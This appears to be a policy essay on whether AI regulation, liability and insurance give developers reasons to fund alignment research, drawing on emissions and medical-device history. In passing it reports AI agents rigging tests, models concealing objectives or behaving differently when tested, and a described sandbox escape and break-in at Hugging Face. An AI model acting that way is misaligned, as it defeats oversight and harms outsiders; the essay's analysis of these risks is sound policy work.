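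Some evidence suggests that early rules help a country's firms. American companies became more inventive than their foreign rivals under the 1970 car law, but *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) describes this lead as temporary. *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Technology* reports that Japan and Germany limited nitrogen oxides before the United States did and developed the control equipment faster. None of this shows that the extra inventions repaid the cost of the rules, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the carmakers had taken the money from other research. One of the better examples for Porter's argument is the ban on ozone-destroying gases in spray cans, which led to pumps that were cheaper than the systems they replaced.

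In AI, Porter's stronger claim is most likely to hold for failures that customers notice. A rule against agents rigging software tests might push a developer to build a more reliable agent that also sells better. But developers already have a commercial reason to fix such failures, so the rules most likely to pay for themselves would also add the least. A rule that stopped agents from breaking into strangers' servers would probably cost the developer money, so it would have to be justified by the harm it prevented.

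### A measurable outcome

The scrubber and car rules both relied on physical measurements. An inspector can compare the sulphur in a plant's coal with the sulphur in its smoke, or measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile, without understanding how the pollution controls work.

Something similar is possible for common alignment failures. A regulator could give a coding agent 3,000 tasks with tests that it could rig. If the agent rigged none of them, the regulator could be about 95 percent confident that it would rig fewer than one in 1,000 on such tasks. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, the regulator would need about 3 million tasks without a failure. This might be affordable for short, automated tasks, but not for week-long projects that people have to check.

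The calculation also depends on the agent acting the same way during the test as it does afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not act the same way, because the company had installed software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI model might learn to behave differently during tests even if nobody at the company developing it intended that. Anthropic has warned investors about models that conceal their objectives, which suggests that the problem is serious.

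Regulators could still write a rule covering the failures they can measure now, but it would draw research towards those failures, just as the 90 percent rule drew engineers towards cheaper scrubbers. If the same researchers would otherwise have studied concealed failures, the rule might improve the measured figures while making the most dangerous failures worse. Research on better tests may therefore have to come first, but a limit on measured failures gives developers little reason to pay for tests that would find more of them.

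### Credible enforcement

A firm has less reason to do research if it expects the government to postpone the deadline. This risk is particularly high with technology-forcing rules, because nobody knows in advance whether firms can comply. If every carmaker had missed the 1975 limits, the EPA would have had to choose between a delay and a year without new cars. A regulator would face a similar choice if millions of people relied on the leading developers' models and none of those developers could meet an alignment standard.

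The car law's interim limits partly addressed this problem. Carmakers won a delay, but they still had to install converters on many cars in 1975. An alignment rule could likewise require a large reduction in some failure by a fixed date, or a smaller reduction if the regulator granted an extension. The smaller reduction would have to be beyond what developers could already achieve, or the extension would remove their reason to do the research.

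Regulators also need to know what limits firms can meet. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes hearings the EPA held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether carmakers really could not meet the limits. Little information was available, because an antitrust settlement had barred the companies from sharing their emissions research since 1969. The carmakers had a reason to stress the difficulties, but companies such as Engelhard hoped to sell catalysts and so wanted to show that the limits were achievable.

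AI has fewer such suppliers. An outside company can sell tests or monitoring software, but it cannot easily retrain another company's model. The developers who would have to meet a stricter standard therefore have most of the knowledge about whether it is feasible. A regulator could get some of that knowledge from a developer that had already solved a problem, since that developer might welcome a standard its competitors could not yet meet. The regulator could also employ its own researchers, as the EPA did when it built a small scrubber to test the technology.

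### A reward for beating the standard

The scrubber evidence suggests that a fixed limit encourages firms to comply more cheaply, while a price on each ton also encourages them to pollute less. The budget model gives the same result for alignment. Suppose one government limits the chance of the model's $50 billion failure to 1 percent and leaves a developer paying for 10 percent of any harm. A second government sets no limit but makes the developer pay for 20 percent. The developer spends $161 million under either policy. The table shows what happens if a new method then makes alignment research twice as productive.

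| | Limit of 1 percent | Developer pays for 20 percent of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Spending before the discovery | $161 million | $161 million |
| Spending after the discovery | $80 million | $115 million |
| Chance of failure before | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of failure after | 1% | 0.5% |
| Value of the discovery to the developer | $80 million | $96 million |

Under the limit, the developer uses the discovery to halve its spending, and the public is no safer. If the developer instead pays for more of the harm, it uses part of the gain from the discovery to reduce the risk. It would also have paid more to make the discovery.

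Taylor and colleagues suggest instead reviewing a standard every five years or so and tightening it as technology improves, so that firms expect a market for better equipment. But Popp points out that this can discourage a regulated firm from improving its technology, since a better result now may bring a stricter limit later. The objection does not apply to an independent supplier, which gains when the government requires everyone to buy its better product. Because AI developers do so much of their own alignment research, they would have more reason than power plants did to keep quiet about what they could achieve. Five years is also too long between reviews when models change substantially within months.

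A regulator could instead offer developers something they want, such as faster approval to release a new model or fewer inspections, in return for results well above the minimum. An AI statute that required only a documented safety process would not reward better results, because a developer could comply fully without making its models any safer. A charge for each failure would reward them, but only if someone could detect the failures and trace them to the developer. A developer would have no way to prove that it had beaten the standard on harm that nobody notices.

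## What current AI rules give firms a reason to research

No law requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to do alignment research. In California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, a developer's main duty is to write down how it manages risk and then do what it wrote. China sets numerical pass marks, but they apply to what a chatbot writes. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

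| Rule | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start date | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Documents, and a process the developer designs |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | The same as California |
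| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | The same as New York | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The same, with an outside check |
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Assess and reduce systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; removal from the market | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | A process, and a level of risk the developer must justify as acceptable |
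| China, generative AI measures | Assess and register public chatbots | Suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws | August 2023 | Documents, and measured results on content |

### California and the states that followed it

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how they decide that a model is dangerous, which safeguards they then apply, and how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but the state's attorney general can sue a developer that does not follow the ones it has published.

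Suppose a developer finds a training method that halves how often its agents break out of their test environments. SB 53 gives the developer no reward for using the method, unless the developer promised in its framework a result that the old method could not deliver. A developer that makes such a promise also takes a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids.

Whether a developer has complied with the law can depend on how its own safety framework is worded. In an early dispute, Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released this model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though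 it also called the wording ambiguous. A developer can prevent the next such dispute by rewriting a sentence and publishing a justification, which costs much less than inventing a safeguard.

A framework can also create demand for safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. A pause is expensive, so a developer that has promised to pause has a reason to find the safeguard that lets work resume. SB 53 makes such promises harder to break, which is probably the best thing it does for research. But the controls in this case were for security, and the law does not require any developer to promise a pause.

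The fines give firms little extra reason to research alignment. In the budget model, a failure does $50 billion of harm. If the state always imposed a $1 million fine after that failure, a developer that already bore 10 percent of the harm would spend about $20,000 more on alignment. Late amendments cut California's maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York made similar cuts, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even a $30 million fine would have added only about $600,000 to the developer's alignment budget.

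New York's law otherwise follows California's closely. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new state office will be able to write regulations, including further reporting requirements. Illinois adds independent audits, which neither other state requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

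Audits address a common complaint about SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An auditor makes it harder for a developer to ignore its framework. But if the framework is weak, the auditor can only check whether the developer followed it. The prospect of an audit may also make developers more careful about what they promise.

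### An incident the state laws missed

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a useful test of these laws because it was a clear case of misalignment that harmed an outsider. All three states define a reportable incident in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury, death or at least $1 billion in property damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

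Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met all of these conditions, and Mission Local reports that the state said the incident did not reach California's threshold. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A method that prevented the break-in would therefore not have spared OpenAI a report required by SB 53.

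Older consumer protection and data privacy laws may have more force here because they don't depend on what a developer wrote in its safety framework. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a letter in which a group of state attorneys general argue that OpenAI may have violated such laws.

### The European Union's rules

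The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a result. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must both assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could do serious damage across society. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

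These penalties are large enough to affect a research budget. A developer with $50 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion. If a fine of that size followed every failure in the budget model, the developer that bears 10 percent of the harm would raise its alignment spending from $92 million to $118 million. Losing access to the European market could cost it even more.

However, the AI Office can fine a developer only for neglecting its duties, and a failure does not prove neglect. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Code, as reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), commits each signatory to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, judge whether its model meets them, and add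 safeguards so that it does. The AI Office can challenge lax criteria, but the Code sets no maximum rate at which a model may deceive its users or escape its controls, so a developer cannot know in advance how much a better alignment method would be worth.

Two of the Code's other provisions could encourage research. Signatories must give "appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing systemic risk, although the Code sets no minimum. Their frameworks must also be "state-of-the-art". The safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) states that it should encourage developers to advance the state of the art.

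A duty to match the state of the art becomes stricter when somebody invents something better. If one developer shows that its new monitor catches twice as much concealed misbehavior, the AI Office can ask its competitors why they don't use a similar one. The inventor gains an advantage because its competitors have to catch up. But if no developer publishes a better method, the standard stays where it is and they all save money. Withholding better methods is easier when there are only a few frontier developers, since each can see what the others are doing.

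The Code started close to existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most measures in a draft. A code like this can make careless developers copy careful ones, which may reduce risk considerably, but the careful ones need to invent little to comply.

Enforcement will probably be gradual. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes formal powers that escalate from requests for information. Talking first is sensible when officials know less than the companies they regulate. It also means a developer can expect a warning, and probably time to respond, before it is penalized for a weak safeguard.

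### China's pass marks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI require companies to assess and register public chatbots that could influence public opinion. Companies prepare the assessment using a 2024 technical document that sets numerical targets. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those that it should answer. At least 90 percent of its sampled answers must be acceptable.

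These are measured results, and training a model to refuse certain requests is a kind of alignment research, so a company whose model refused too little or too much had a clear reason to find a better training method. But the tests concern content, especially political content, and have little to do with agents that deceive their developers or attack outsiders. As with the 90 percent scrubbers, a company also gains nothing under the rule by going from 95 to 99 percent. The targets may change. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that China's economic planning agency intends to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems over their whole life cycle.

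### New research or new paperwork

No one has estimated how much alignment research, if any, these rules have produced. As the rules approached, the companies' visible work was mostly writing and revising documents. That was not entirely new, because SB 53 records that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily.

Documents of this kind require little research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for them, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR does not consider the template state of the art. A developer could fill in much of it by describing what its staff already do.

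KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger points. One would expect this from a law that punishes broken promises but does not require strong ones. But competition between the companies would explain it equally well, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the timing alone.

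Research on testing is the kind most likely to have grown, because developers have to report the results of their risk assessments. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment triggers a duty to report and has no minimum standard, a company has a reason to make the assessment less rigorous or skip it.

In principle, an economist could compare developers just above and below the $500 million revenue threshold, much as Calel and Dechezleprêtre did for Europe's carbon market. But few AI developers are near the threshold, and the economist would also need figures on alignment staff or compute that the laws do not require developers to publish.

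### Signals that weaken the incentive

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models kept their duties, but they sell to companies that build high-risk systems, and those companies now have less reason to demand a more reliable model this year. AI firms have also seen that the EU can postpone its deadlines.

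A developer in the United States may reasonably doubt that a strict state AI standard would survive. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In November 2026, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

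Other signs point towards stricter rules. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Trump's new AI task force has ordered work on incident reporting, and they consider it politically untenable to override state laws without an equivalent federal standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that a California bill introduced in December would set minimum spending on safety and security. American developers therefore face more uncertainty about regulation than they did a year ago, but the threat of it is probably no weaker.

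A firm that limits military use of its models can lose government business. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case and warns investors that customers may demand extra contractual protections.

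The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority in the appeal accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Much alignment research is meant to give developers that ability. If large customers come to see it as a threat, developers may put more effort into methods that let the customer control the model, and less into methods that make it follow the developer's intentions.

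### Transparency first

Many supporters of these laws see them as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making developers disclose what they know, so that lawmakers can write better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

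The scrubber rules support part of this case, because a standard set too early could steer alignment research towards the failures that are easiest to measure. It would also miss concealed misalignment, which nobody can yet test for reliably.

The main objection to starting with transparency laws is that it is too slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Anthropic's chief executive for recommending this approach while expecting "powerful AI" within one or two years. Almost three years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the signing of SB 53, and the article argues that there is little reason to expect stricter laws to follow in less than one. Amodei reasonably worries that badly designed rules would produce "safety theater", but this does not solve the timing problem.

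Induced innovation theory suggests another weakness, which is that disclosure informs lawmakers about a danger but does not by itself make a solution more profitable. It can help where somebody already has a reason to pay for one, as energy labels did for room air conditioners. Those labels reported the same measures for every air conditioner, but SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. A hospital therefore cannot use the published reports to work out which of two AI models is less likely to deceive it.

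A transparency law could still encourage research if it committed the government to a later standard, with a target and a date like those in the 1970 car law. SB 53 contains no such commitment. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. A developer planning its research budget cannot tell from the law what standard of alignment it might have to meet, or when.

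## Liability and research on safety

A court can make an AI developer pay for harm even if no legislature has set a standard for alignment. The developer then bears a larger share of the cost of that harm.

Liability should matter most for failures that harm people who are not the firm's customers. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the case for making firms liable to their own customers is weak for a wide range of products, because a firm that sells dangerous goods loses sales anyway. They contrast this with liability to strangers, who can't respond to the danger by buying less from the firm.

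### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In simple models both rules lead firms to take the right amount of care, but they give firms different incentives to look for better methods.

Suppose a developer already does everything its competitors do, which leaves a 1 percent chance of the budget model's $50 billion failure. If it is strictly liable for 20 percent of the harm, it expects to pay $100 million. A new monitoring method that halves the risk and costs $20 million to run would leave it $30 million better off, so it has a reason to pay for the research. Under negligence, the same developer already meets the standard and expects to pay nothing, so the new method would cost it $20 million and save it no damages.

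A developer that invents a better monitor could increase its own liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that courts usually judge a firm's care against the best practices of its industry. Once the developer shows that the monitor works, a court may expect every developer to use it, including the inventor. An industry can therefore limit its liability by keeping its standards low.

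Negligence liability pushes careless firms to copy careful ones, as does the EU Code's duty to match the state of the art. It also helps companies that sell monitoring software, once courts expect developers to use it. But most alignment research takes place inside the companies that would have to meet any new standard that results, so strict liability probably gives them a stronger reason to do it.

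### Why research can rise and then fall

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s, using the cost of product liability insurance to measure the risk of being sued. At its average level, liability raised research spending relative to firm size by 15 percent. The effect was positive where expected liability costs were low or moderate and negative where they were very high. It was stronger for research on products than for research on how to make them, which fits the courts' growing interest in defective designs.

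The study compares different firms instead of following the same firms through a change in the law. Firms in risky industries may pay more for insurance and also do more research for other reasons, so the 15 percent figure is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the later studies of medical devices.

The fall at very high costs is easy to explain, because a firm can stop selling the product. Econlib gives the example of the drug company G. D. Searle, which spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending itself against four lawsuits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device. The device brought in only $11 million a year, so Searle dropped it. The budget model leaves this out because its firm always stays in the market. A real AI developer facing heavy liability for medical advice could make its model more reliable or make it refuse medical questions.

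### What happened when states capped damages

Many American states limit the damages that a court can award for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that when a cap was in force, inventors in that state applied for about 14 percent fewer medical device patents, or roughly four fewer a year in a typical state. Their data cover 1985 to 2005, when 25 states introduced or removed a cap. If fear of lawsuits held back invention, the caps should have increased patenting.

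The caps worked mainly through doctors, since federal law already shielded many device makers from claims under state law. A doctor who worries about malpractice suits will pay for a device that makes a bad outcome less likely. In Galasso and Luo's model, a doctor chooses the device with the highest value of

benefit to the patient − (chance of a bad outcome × expected cost of a dispute)

The table shows how this could work for three imaginary devices.

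| Device | Benefit | Chance of a bad outcome | Net value if a dispute costs $5,000 | Net value if a dispute costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual device | $600 | 5% | $350 | $500 |
| New, safer device | $500 | 2% | $400 | $460 |
| New, riskier device | $750 | 9% | $300 | $570 |

The doctor buys the safer device when disputes are expensive, which gives its inventor a market. If a cap on damages makes disputes cheaper, the doctor prefers the device that is riskier but does patients more good. Liability can therefore discourage some inventions while encouraging others. The model predicts that a cap will reduce innovation overall if the usual device is risky enough, because many of the possible new devices are then valuable mainly for avoiding lawsuits.

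The evidence fits this prediction. Patents fell much more in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopedics, than in dentistry and optics, where the fall was small and could have been due to chance. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not change, which makes it less likely that invention was declining generally in the states with caps. The caps had no clear effect on the most cited or least cited patents.

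A law that made hospitals and banks liable for their AI systems' mistakes could therefore increase alignment research even if it never mentioned developers. But these customers would need to be able to tell which model was safer, and the effect may not be the same size for AI. Much of the fall came from practicing doctors who invented devices in the states where they worked, and AI has no close equivalent. Most of the response also took more than five years to appear.

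### When suppliers walk away

Liability can also cut off the materials that inventors need. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold polymers to the makers of medical implants. A type of jaw implant began to fail, and its leading manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients sued DuPont, which could still pay damages. Suppliers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. Many of these companies stopped supplying implant makers because the legal risk was large and the market was very small.

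*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared US patents on implants with those on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on products that had not failed. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials, rather than a general loss of interest in implants, caused much of the decline. Patents on the polymers did not fall, because the suppliers had many other customers.

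In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later, but the researchers did not try to estimate precisely how much of the recovery was due to the law. They estimated the cost of the lost devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefit to patients of any injuries avoided.

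Galasso and Luo expect the same problem wherever a large supplier serves many industries, the harms are hard to predict, and the small firms that use its product may go bankrupt. They mention AI as a natural setting. If a start-up with few assets built a medical assistant on a frontier model, injured patients would sue the model's developer, which might then refuse to serve medical start-ups. However, an exemption like the one Congress gave polymer suppliers would be risky in AI. DuPont sold a raw material and had no role in designing the jaw implant, whereas a frontier developer determines much of how the finished assistant behaves. Exempting the developer would remove liability from the company best able to do the alignment research.

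### What firms do while a lawsuit is running

The studies of caps and insurance costs measure the effect of the threat of lawsuits. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied the effect of actual lawsuits, using data on 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a large group of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, the companies being sued became about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of new products in the same category. The drop was about half as large for competitors in that category. Other categories were not affected, and applications recovered starting around the second year after the litigation ended.

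The companies did not file fewer patents during this time, so they seem to have kept inventing while delaying new products. They may have delayed partly because lawyers can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. An AI developer in court over a deceptive model might hesitate to release a more honest one, or to publish a paper explaining what it had fixed, for the same reason.

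Products introduced during and after the lawsuits appeared to be safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and companies filed more safety-related patents. The first measure is rough because nobody knew how often each device was used, so the share could fall just because people reported more minor faults.

These results can be reconciled. A moderate threat of liability increases research when the people who bear it can buy or develop something safer, as doctors and large manufacturers could. It reduces research when the threat is large compared with the profit and the firm can leave the market, as the polymer suppliers did. A lawsuit already in progress mostly delays new products. A frontier developer is unlikely to abandon its main business over a moderate increase in liability, but it might well give up a small, risky use of its models.

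### Why liability is weaker for the largest harms

A firm is judgment-proof if it could owe more in damages than its assets are worth. Damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it. Suppose a developer is strictly liable for all the harm from a failure but has only $20 billion to pay with. The other assumptions are the same as in the budget model.

| Total harm | What the firm can pay | Alignment spending | Remaining probability of failure | Expected harm to everyone |
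|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | All of it | $322 million | 0.2% | $100 million |
| $50 billion | $20 billion | $230 million | 0.5% | $250 million |
| $5 trillion | $20 billion | $230 million | 0.5% | $25 billion |
| $5 trillion | All of it | $782 million | 0.002% | $100 million |

Once the harm exceeds $20 billion, the firm spends the same amount no matter how much worse the disaster could be. This makes liability a poor guide to which dangers deserve the most research, even if the firm takes every lawsuit seriously.

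Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considered in 2025 whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion claim, about as much as insurers will cover for one company. It concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to ask their investors for more money, and that several start-ups probably could not. Anthropic's cash now far exceeds $20 billion, so the conclusion about it is out of date. The largest developers can now pay for a serious accident, but not for a catastrophe that costs trillions.

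Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem. He suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. A start-up that expects to fail if it falls behind its competitors has little reason to worry about a lawsuit that might ruin it later. The government may also rescue an important company or pay for part of the clean-up, which further reduces the firm's share of the cost.

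Victims also have to prove who harmed them. If AI agents from three companies interact and crash a payment system, each company can blame the other two, and Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for many such harms under current law. Sometimes victims don't know that they have a case. Between 1999 and 2019, the US medical device regulator let some manufacturers report problems to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely but hidden ones did not. Confidential reports of AI incidents could likewise help a regulator without putting any legal pressure on developers.

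Delay can also weaken the incentive that liability creates. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought their largest lawsuits decades later, when many of the managers responsible had left. AI failures may come to light sooner, but even the seven years of a typical device case is a long time in AI development. Seven years ago, OpenAI's most advanced language model was GPT-2, which had trouble staying on topic for a page. A developer can anticipate a lawsuit and act early, but it has less reason to do so if the managers who set this year's budget expect to be gone before the verdict.

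### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around some of these limits in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No court can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, but a system capable of such a disaster may first cause smaller harm that someone can sue over. In that smaller case, Weil would let the court add punitive damages, damages beyond the victim's loss, to reflect how much worse the failure could have been.

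Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm for which nobody could recover damages, so the expected harm is $10 million. The model also has a 10 percent chance of causing a small accident of the same type. If a court would award $100 million in punitive damages after the small accident, the developer's expected punitive damages at release are $10 million, equal to the expected harm from the disaster. The developer then has a reason to pay for research that makes both less likely. Weil's proposal might suit a case like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which had an identifiable victim and a cause that could do far more damage in a more capable model.

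The obvious difficulty is estimating the probability, given here as 1 in 100,000. Experts disagree about such probabilities by large factors, and a jury's tenfold error would make the award ten times too large or too small. But ignoring the danger is also an estimate, because it sets the extra damages at zero. A rough figure could be better than zero if courts did not systematically exaggerate the probability.

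American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil wants them available without either. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the small accident did $1 million of harm, the $100 million award would be a hundred times the compensation. A legislature could change the requirement of malice or recklessness more easily than the limit on the size of the award.

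The proposal also depends on dangerous systems first causing small accidents that lead to lawsuits. A model that hides its objectives until it can act on them might cause none. A developer could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger, for instance by blocking only the type of break-in that led to the lawsuit. Near-miss damages would therefore encourage research most on failures that have the same cause at every scale, and least on concealed misalignment.

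Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, since large punitive damages do little to deter a company that can't pay them.

### How insurance could pay for research

Insurance can replace a small chance of a huge liability with a yearly premium. If the judgment-proof developer still has a 0.5 percent chance of owing $20 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year, before the insurer's costs. If the developer's research halved that risk and the insurer could verify the reduction, the premium would fall by $50 million, and the saving would appear in the next year's accounts.

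However, an insured firm has less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce the risk outweigh the firm's reduced caution. Trout collects evidence from many industries on when that happens. He has some interest in what it shows, since he works for a company that insures AI systems, although that company did not fund the research.

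Insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they have a few large clients and could lose a lot on any of them. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Insurance against rare, large pollution spills and leaks appears to have made them less likely, but insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made it worse. Trout also finds better results when clients own the insurer, because they keep any savings.

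Some insurers have gone further and paid for research. Car insurers funded an institute that developed crash tests long before the American government had its own. They also lobbied for compulsory airbags, which may be another reason airbags eventually returned.

Insurers tend to offer small clients a standard policy and set the price from past claims. They entered the market for cyberattack insurance this way, with low limits and many exclusions, and expanded as they collected data. A firm can learn little from its premium about the value of a new safety method, because the premium won't change until insurers have seen from years of claims that the method works.

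Insurers often refuse to cover new and potentially ruinous risks, as many did with terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An exclusion can still be useful. Before 2000, insurers excluded losses from the Y2K bug, a fault in how older software stored dates, and pressed their clients to fix it. Existing policies probably cover many ordinary mistakes by AI, but they generally exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, and insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. Trout expects that any insurer willing to cover an AI catastrophe might charge more than 10 percent of the policy limit each year. For $20 billion of cover, that would be over $2 billion, more than twenty times the fair premium in the example. A price based mostly on the insurer's ignorance would not fall much when the developer's models improved.

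Insurers can also save money by helping clients avoid blame. Trout cites evidence that some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings about an attack hidden. This would be particularly harmful in alignment research, which depends on exact records of how models misbehaved. Under clear, strict liability, a firm gains less by hiding carelessness, because it has to pay whether or not it was careless.

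Even a conscientious insurer may spend too little on research. If it funds research that makes a client safer, a competitor can offer that client a lower premium without having paid for the research. A single insurer would avoid this problem. Trout recommends requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, which would amount to a compulsory joint research fund. He expects it to pay for work on controlling untrustworthy agents and testing for dangerous capabilities, but not for entirely new kinds of AI that its clients don't yet sell. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer might oppose better methods, since a higher standard of care would expose all its clients to more claims.

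### The lawsuits so far

The best-known lawsuits over AI behavior concern chatbots and people in distress. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Garcia argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including the product liability claims. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and that the company had rushed the model's release.

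In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoid delusions of her son, who killed her. This suit is closer to the problem of harm to outsiders, because Adams was not the user and could not have protected herself by choosing a safer chatbot.

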